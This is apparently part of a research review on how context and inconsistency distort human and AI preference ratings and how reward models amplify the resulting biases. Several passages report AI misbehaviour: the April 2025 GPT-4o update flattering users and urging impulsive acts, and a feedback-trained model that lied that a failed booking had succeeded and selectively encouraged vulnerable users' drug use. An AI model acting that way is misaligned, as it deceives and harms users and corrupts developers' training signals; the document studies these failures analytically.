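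A capable model is therefore less likely than earlier models to depend on the order of questions, just as it is less likely to depend on the order of answers, but it may still be more sensitive to order than people are. In data collected for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of presentation strongly affected how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged people in different professions, but it had no significant effect on about 600 human participants in an earlier study.

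Earlier scores are harder for AI judges to ignore. Some developers have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the previous score may remain in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

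Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.4, which cut their shares of passing scores by 22 and 14 percentage points. But a closer look at a few cases found that it made little difference how low the earlier score was, whereas in the experiment with social security numbers, higher digits went with higher prices. The models may have responded more to the earlier judge's rejection of the text than to the score itself.

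A human editor might also look harder at a piece that a colleague had rejected, and the models were given no sign that the score was random. But a judge that defers to an earlier score doesn't give a developer an independent second opinion. In a test on company data labeled by people, incorrect earlier labels led the judges to repeat the error in about 10% of the cases they had otherwise judged correctly.

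*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports a similar influence from a model's own previous answers, which affect its later ones in ways that vary between models and even between system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

Using several AI judges instead of one may not solve the problem, because they tend to fail on the same material. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts that made typed decision models change their verdicts were largely the same ones that affected the 2026 language models, with a correlation of .95. Human raters work in different moods and on different days, but thousands of comparisons sent to AI judges in one fixed layout all share the same context, so the bias it introduces doesn't average out.

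## Repeated and reworded judgements in existing preference data

A simple way to check a rater is to ask the same question twice. If someone gives the same text two very different scores, at least one of the scores depends on something besides the text. Most preference datasets don't allow this check because developers seldom pay for the same judgement twice. A few contain repeats or near-repeats by accident, and Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of these for pairs of similar items scored by the same person.

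The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each opening message went to up to four models, and the person scored every response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. At each later turn it produced two responses to the same message, and the person scored both.

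In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. To get a full range of harm, they had a language model rewrite each of several thousand original requests at eleven levels, from benign to plainly dangerous. They then selected the 150, with at most two from the same original.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to measure how close two prompts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. They paired prompts with a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and at least 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

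| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that typical raters are routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. In the published paper, they state that raters' answers often do not reflect genuine preferences. They are more cautious in the conference listing, titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, where they argue for systematically examining the assumption that answers reflect genuine preferences.

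### Similar prompts with different responses

People in PRISM scored responses, but the similarity threshold applied to prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had the same response. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different responses, which was their task in PRISM.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried prompt-similarity thresholds from 0.60 to 1.00 on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs. The share of inconsistent pairs stayed between 54% and 55%, which they present as a sign that the result is robust. But if differences between prompts caused many of the gaps, the share should have fallen as the prompts became more alike. The flat rate suggests that most gaps come from differences between responses, which the threshold ignores.

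The two pools also make the PRISM figures hard to interpret. At the same threshold of 0.90, the main analysis has 683 pairs, of which 19.9% are inconsistent, and the wider pool has 43,933, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% in the table and the reported average gap of 23.7 points both look more like figures for the wider pool. For the smaller pool to have that average gap, the fifth of its pairs that are inconsistent would have to differ by about 60 points on average.

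In PluriHarms, people scored the prompts themselves, so different responses can't explain the gaps. But a threshold of 0.70 allows pairs of prompts that differ in substance. Only seven pairs met it, each scored by nearly all the raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares its pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. Their average scores were 28 and 51. The headline rate of 35.7% counts such differences as inconsistent even when they go in the expected direction. According to the paper's breakdown, that was true of 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of scores.

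The researchers considered the other three pairs to be the same request in different words. On these, 29% of raters' score pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These figures are better estimates of how much wording matters, and they are still large. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

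Those two requests may not be equivalent. Raters gave the first an average score of 80 and the second 65, and a person who knows little about reactors might reasonably find a request to ignore alarms more sinister than one to maximise power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, which the paper lists as a limitation. The most consistent pair asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both versions had an average score of 6, so most raters had little room to score them differently.

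Ghafouri and colleagues set the cut-off at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of raters' score shifts. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third will exceed one standard deviation however careful the raters are. The number of pairs above the cut-off is therefore a weaker guide to data quality than the size of the shifts.

### Forty-four identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 pairs, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They sorted these into four categories, which they regard as ranging from no signal about a person's values to a strong one.

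| Category | What the rater is doing | Pairs | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without holding any view | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the response or the task | 4 | 31.0 | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
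| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Expressing a real but unstable view | 1 | 22.0 | An AI's agreement with a remark about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related, as if many had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, look for better ways to ask about constructed preferences, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

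Scores alone can't determine a pair's category, because the average gaps in the three largest categories are within six points of each other. The researchers relied mainly on the content. They called a pair a non-attitude when the response was clearly good or bad and they could think of no plausible preference about it. They put all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They cite this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it largely follows from how they sorted the pairs. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

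The greeting scores have another possible explanation. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, so someone who opened with "Hello" may have scored a greeting low when another model's was friendlier and high when it was the best available. That person would have had a preference, and the differing scores would be a context effect.

Many of the 44 pairs may not come from separate occasions, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as a test of stability over time. Some of the prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which hardly anyone would type in two different conversations. Since PRISM collected two responses from one model at every turn after the first, the rater was probably looking at two copies of the same text. The rater might then assume the task requires different scores, or move one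 slider and barely touch the other.

The 44 pairs also cannot show how common any category is in PRISM as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at pairs that were already inconsistent, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of those pairs, not of PRISM's 68,371 scored responses.

### Flipped harm labels

The paper's most striking claim about consequences is that leaving out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency behind this claim doesn't use repeats. Language models assigned the PluriHarms prompts to themes such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated:

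inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts about one theme can differ greatly in harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

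The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Across all raters, the inconsistency ratio correlated with the average harm score at −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the data too permissive.

Raters who score near the top of the scale may just have less room to look inconsistent. As an invented example, suppose two raters see the same differences between ten prompts, but the strict one scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100.

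| Rater | Scores on five milder prompts | Scores on five serious prompts | Ratio for the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.27 |
| Strict | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0.12 |

In the serious theme, the variance is 250 for the lenient rater and 80 for the strict one. After dividing by each rater's variance across all ten prompts (917 and 684), the strict rater still looks more than twice as consistent. In the milder theme, the strict rater looks somewhat less consistent, with a ratio of 0.37 against the lenient rater's 0.27. The effect on a rater's overall ratio therefore depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. This could explain part of the correlation of −.65, though probably not all of it.

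The 18.6% figure seems to combine the results of two opposite filters, one keeping the more consistent half of raters and the other the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and let the majority decide whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half labelled 17 of the 150 prompts differently (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half labelled 11 differently. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

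Some labels would change if a developer dropped any half of the raters. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, with 64% from the three middle levels of harm, and small changes in a panel can push such prompts across the cutoff of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison with dropping a random half.

Dropping the less consistent raters would also remove many of the lenient ones, and leniency may be a real view about harm. In the PluriHarms data, people with more experience of abuse online gave higher harm scores, while more educated people gave lower ones. These effects were small, but they look more like differences in outlook than mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues say whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model is still an open question.

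### Inattention or a weak preference

Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether the raters were just not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This rules out a dataset full of people clicking at random, but not lapses in attention, since someone can pass a check and then skim a response half an hour later, and PRISM took people 70 minutes on average. The link with content also partly results from the researchers' own sorting.

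Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is and how hard each item is. On this view, someone who picks answer A three times in four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that follow the wording or the order. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgements, which ordinary noise would not explain, though this argument is only as reliable as the inconsistency ratio.

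Planned repeats give a cleaner measurement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a query they had previously sent to ChatGPT. One response was written with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 comparisons in total, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The other 32% were not all reversals, because people could also answer "about the same". Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance.

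Setting aside that middle option, suppose a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. They then agree with themselves at this rate:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, which would mean that raters had a moderate preference in every comparison and followed it four times in five. The same 68% could also come from raters who had a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%, since half of the random choices would match when repeated. Almost two-thirds of the comparisons would then carry no information about preference, whereas in the first case they would all carry some. We can't distinguish the two cases with one repeat per comparison. We could with many repeats, because the answers to each comparison would favor one side about 80% of the time in the first case, and would be either unanimous or about evenly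 split in the second.

How consistently raters agree with themselves also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then judged them again later with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and changed it by one point in the other eight. The sample is tiny, but similarity may be easier to judge consistently because raters don't have to decide what they like.

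### Choices that change between sessions

The largest of these repeat studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Everyone made 60 choices per session, and six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients, which made the repeats harder to recognise. After they excluded sessions with failed attention checks, 404 people had three to five valid sessions, on average about two days apart.

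People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are more than random noise, but random noise would also reverse close decisions more often than easy ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

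Their better evidence comes from all the choices in a session, which they used to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. Nearly half of the participants (196) gave relatively stable answers, and this group relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The choices would look the same under either of two explanations. These participants may have grown tired and stopped reading the whole list, in which case a developer should trust their early choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are better.

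Another 153 people changed both their answers and the apparent weights behind them. Some may have been revising their views, and others may have been answering carelessly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot separate legitimate changes of mind from arbitrary ones, even over several sessions, and that researchers also need people's reasons. But stated reasons can be unreliable too, as the experiments with switched choices showed. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that the people with the most stable answers gave importance scores that matched their choices worst, apparently because they based their choices on a few features but said that many mattered. This difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

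### Consistent but biased raters

Raters can be consistent because of a bias rather than a real preference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater has no real preference between two answers but picks the longer one 90% of the time because it looks more thorough. If the same answer is longer when the comparison is repeated, this rater will make the same choice 82% of the time. Another rater slightly prefers one answer and picks it 70% of the time, so they will repeat their choice only 58% of the time. A developer who kept only the more consistent rater's judgements would discard the real preference and train on the bias.

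AI judges often repeat their own judgements more closely than people do. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed 50 research papers twice. The model's second assessments were closer to its first than the people's were to theirs. This consistency is not evidence that the model's assessments were more accurate.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own method. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent while judging different qualities. Repeating or rewording the items would not reveal this, so they suggest interviewing raters and comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

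Shared working conditions could hide a bias in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material may change which responses raters reward. This is a hypothesis, and they present no new data from raters. If they are right, raters who stay under the same strain could repeat their earlier answers and agree with their colleagues despite the bias. To detect it, a developer would have to repeat the judgements under different conditions, such as after a period of easier work.

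## What a reward model learns when context has shaped the ratings

If a rater tends to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, even if nobody wants long answers. The damage from this bias depends on how the reward model turns choices into scores and how strongly developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

### Adding context to the Bradley-Terry model

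The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers use the formula in reverse to infer scores from comparisons. If A wins a share p of many comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds.

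To allow for context, let c(A) be whatever the rating conditions add to the appeal of A, and c(B) the same for B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) + c(A) − r(B) − c(B)])

When a rater compares two answers, a bad mood that lowers their opinion of both equally still cancels out. But when people score one answer at a time, a model will look worse than it is if irritated raters happen to score most of its answers. Even in a comparison, irritation may affect the two answers unequally, because an irritated rater may have less patience with long ones.

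A context that favours one kind of answer raises that kind's learned scores, because raters' choices depend only on the sum of r and c. If the true scores are r(A) = 1.0 and r(B) = 1.2, A should win 45% of the time. If something about the rating page adds 0.5 to A, A wins 57% instead, and more comparisons would only make the developers more confident in that figure.

| Context during rating | A's share of wins | Learned value of r(A) − r(B) | A's share of the model's answers after training |
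|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.0% | −0.20 | 12% |
| Always adds 0.5 to A | 57.4% | 0.30 | 95% |
| Adds 0.5 to A half the time, otherwise neutral | 51.2% | 0.05 | 62% |
| Adds 0.5 to A half the time and to B half the time | 45.3% | −0.19 | 13% |

Mixing ratings from the biased context with ratings from a neutral one still leaves A ahead. Mixing them with ratings from an equal and opposite context almost recovers the raters' true preference. A small error remains because the logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so the push towards A moves slightly more votes than the push towards B. Developers can balance a bias towards the left or right answer by shuffling the answers, but a rater's wish to be agreeable has no obvious opposite.

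The last column uses a formula for idealised training from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Training multiplies each answer's original share by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. In the table, the original model gives A and B equally often, and β is 10. If the context leads to A getting 57% of the raters' votes, the trained model gives A 95% of the time. With a β of 1, it would give A 57% of the time.

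Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much. If each answer is equally likely to be of kind A or kind B, and every A beats every B by just 0.05, choosing the best of four will produce an A 94% of the time.

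Real datasets contain many different answers of each kind, and the kind that wins most comparisons doesn't always get the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average of the log odds determines which kind scores higher. For example, answers that agree with a user's mistake might win 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, an especially good one. The agreeing answers would win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds would be −0.09, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

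### Random errors and errors in one direction

Errors with no consistent direction do less harm. Wu, whose experiment showed how often raters fail to object when their choices are switched, also tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, where 50% makes the labels no better than coin tosses.

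One measure of the damage was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Wu estimated that swapping 16% of the labels would halve the margin for the smaller model (86 million parameters), and swapping 33% would halve it for the larger one (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the answer people preferred higher, fell little at first. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%.

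The formula explains most of this difference. Take a pair on which raters choose the better answer 75% of the time. Swapping a random 10% of the labels lowers that to 70%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 60%. The learned margin shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85 and then to 0.41, but the better answer stays ahead until the swaps reach 50%, and accuracy measures only which answer is ahead. A halved margin also doesn't mean that half the information is lost, since developers could offset a uniform shrinkage by optimizing harder for high scores.

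Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the chosen answers with the model trained on unswapped labels. Selection improved the average score by 0.335 when the labels were unswapped, but not at all when 50% were swapped. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. Developers who watched only those scores would think the answers were getting better.

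Swaps did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. Swapping the closest 30% of pairs made the smaller model reverse its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for swapping the clearest 30%. This matters because close pairs are also where answer order most often determines an AI judge's choice, and probably where context sways people most.

These reward models were small, and Wu did not train a language model on their scores. The original labels already contained errors before any were swapped.

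Disagreement among raters can be fairly harmless too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team had three people judge each comparison in a set. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per comparison matched unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, and one trained only on unanimous comparisons did no better, at 70.9%. But unanimous raters may share the same bias.

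Random swaps only approximate context effects, which often push votes in one direction. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 1.2, the context changed about 12 votes in every 100, all towards A, and reversed the result. Swapping 12% of the votes at random would have raised A's share only from 45% to 46%. Wu also kept the test labels clean. In practice, test labels often come from the same raters and software as the training labels, so a reward model that has learned the bias may score better on the test than one that has not.

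### Features that come with good answers

A reward model can learn a bias that no rater has, because comparisons record which answer won but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the winner contained the word in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1%. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, of 36% to 1%.

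The reward model trained on these rankings preferred the answer containing "AI" in 77% of pairs that were otherwise similar. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 itself had preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. The bias did not grow when the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good.

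The word "AI" is a confounder here, like the gloomy question that only town A heard. Better labels alone would not have fixed the problem. Best-of-N selection increased the use of "AI" even with outside reward models that did not favor the word, because the better answers available contained it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot can affect the reports that developers use to train it, because its answers change the mood and beliefs of the people who rate them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

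OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

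OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The account is stronger evidence of how the company's checks failed. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

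The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of user feedback. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a model trained to agree will do well in both training and the test.

### Hearts, thumbs and simulated users

Meta has published a more direct test of training on approval, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). People can leave a heart on a message from the Meta AI chatbot, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a language model with different weights on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

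| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The model became more cheerful, but it also asked about half as many follow-up questions and began to say goodbye for no reason, in some conversations at every turn.

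People often leave a heart as they close a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The hearts depended partly on this context, but the reward model attributed them to the word, even though its input included up to ten turns of the conversation.

Hearts carried some information, since people who left more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to return the following week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at .95 with the rate of hearts people gave. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation is little evidence of how reliable the score is once a model is trained to raise it.

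Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings of Meta's AI characters. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted their reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.

The models that predicted thumbs ratings also relied too heavily on how the user had felt earlier in the conversation. If a good mood raised the score of every possible reply equally, it would cancel out, because training compares replies to the same conversation. However, the chatbot wrote half of that conversation, and if training rewards it over several turns, it could get higher scores for later replies by first putting the user in a good mood. The team decided not to train directly on these predictions and used them only to help choose training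 examples.

Even the preferences the team had collected more carefully were of limited use as a training target. A reward model scored the twelfth version of the characters higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement fell in the live test. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. Engagement is a poor measure of whether people are better off, so the test shows only that the reward model had stopped predicting what users would do.

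In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model can earn approval by harmful means. They had language models play the users and trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings these users gave. In one setting, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

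In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging them, and the researchers gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. This behaviour would hardly show in an average over all users.

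The experiments show that a model can find and exploit a weakness in a small part of its feedback after only a few rounds of training. They can't show how often real people would reward bad behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it.

### How strongly people favour agreement

Newer studies measure the bias towards agreement directly, and most find it smaller and less uniform than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

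A reward model may score agreement higher because it doesn't know the right answer, even if its raters were unbiased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices instead, using an AI grader to measure how much each answer in three sets of human comparisons validated the user's claim.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Preferred answer less validating |
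|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter, particularly because the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Yet when ties are excluded, raters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 57% that became 95% in the invented example. Some of that preference is justified, since agreeing with a correct claim is good. But a reward model may learn from these cases to value agreement in general, even where it is inappropriate.

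How people rated the answers may also matter. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more validating answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values, it trailed by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, perhaps because that person shares the mistake. The gap fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because the datasets also differ in topics, users and models.

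An AI judge's instructions are part of the context that shapes its ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model on the verdicts of judges told either to emphasise or to play down these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

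In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain tested how people rate an assistant that disagrees with them. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the uninstructed version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

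Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. An AI grader found the final emails similar in quality across all four groups. With only about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

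### Contaminated reports and short-sighted preferences

The low ratings for the objective assistant may have been accurate, since being contradicted is less pleasant than being agreed with. A report is contaminated when something irrelevant changes it, so that it no longer matches what the person prefers. An accurate report can still be a bad training target if the person prefers the flattering answer now but will regret it later.

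Someone who asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a café might rate a flattering answer at 8 and a frank one at 6 right after the conversation, but rate them at 3 and 8 a year later. Shuffling the answers, changing the layout and asking on different days that week would all confirm the first ratings, because they accurately measure what the person thinks at the time. Only asking again later would reveal the problem. Waiting would do much less about contamination, since someone who favours the answer on the left today will probably still favour it next year.

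The goodbyes at Meta came from contamination, because a heart at the end of a chat didn't mean the user wanted chats to end sooner. In the failed booking, by contrast, the user really was satisfied, but only because the model had lied about what it had done.

The GPT-4o episode is harder to classify. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But flattery may also have put users in a good mood that raised their ratings of whatever else the answer contained. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone cannot distinguish this effect from the short-term focus OpenAI described.

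Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence of short-sighted approval among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that might leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average.

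Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers do not show that the same people had given a thumbs-up, and they accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot rather than a passing one.

Regret was also far from universal. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, still held those beliefs when they returned to the conversation. If OpenAI or Anthropic asked for ratings again months later, users who regretted their messages could correct their earlier approval, but those who still believed what the chatbot told them would probably approve again.

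## Whether a true preference can be inferred from answers that depend on context

Asking for ratings again months later corrects the earlier ones only if the later answers should take precedence, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they should. *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) shows how much trouble this uncertainty can cause for an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants and then provide it.

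The system is in a room with a person and a closed window. The person values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The system can suggest leaving the window closed or opening it. It can also suggest a video about mountain climbing, which makes the person think of fresh air and raises the value of an open window to 4. Or it can suggest looking up the local pollution, which irrationally frightens the person and raises the value of a closed window to 3.

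A system that maximises the value people express will suggest the video. The person then opens the window and is happy with the result. If they had read about pollution instead, they would have been happy with the window closed, so their approval is no evidence that the system served them well. Asking them again next month wouldn't help, because Armstrong assumes the change in their values is permanent.

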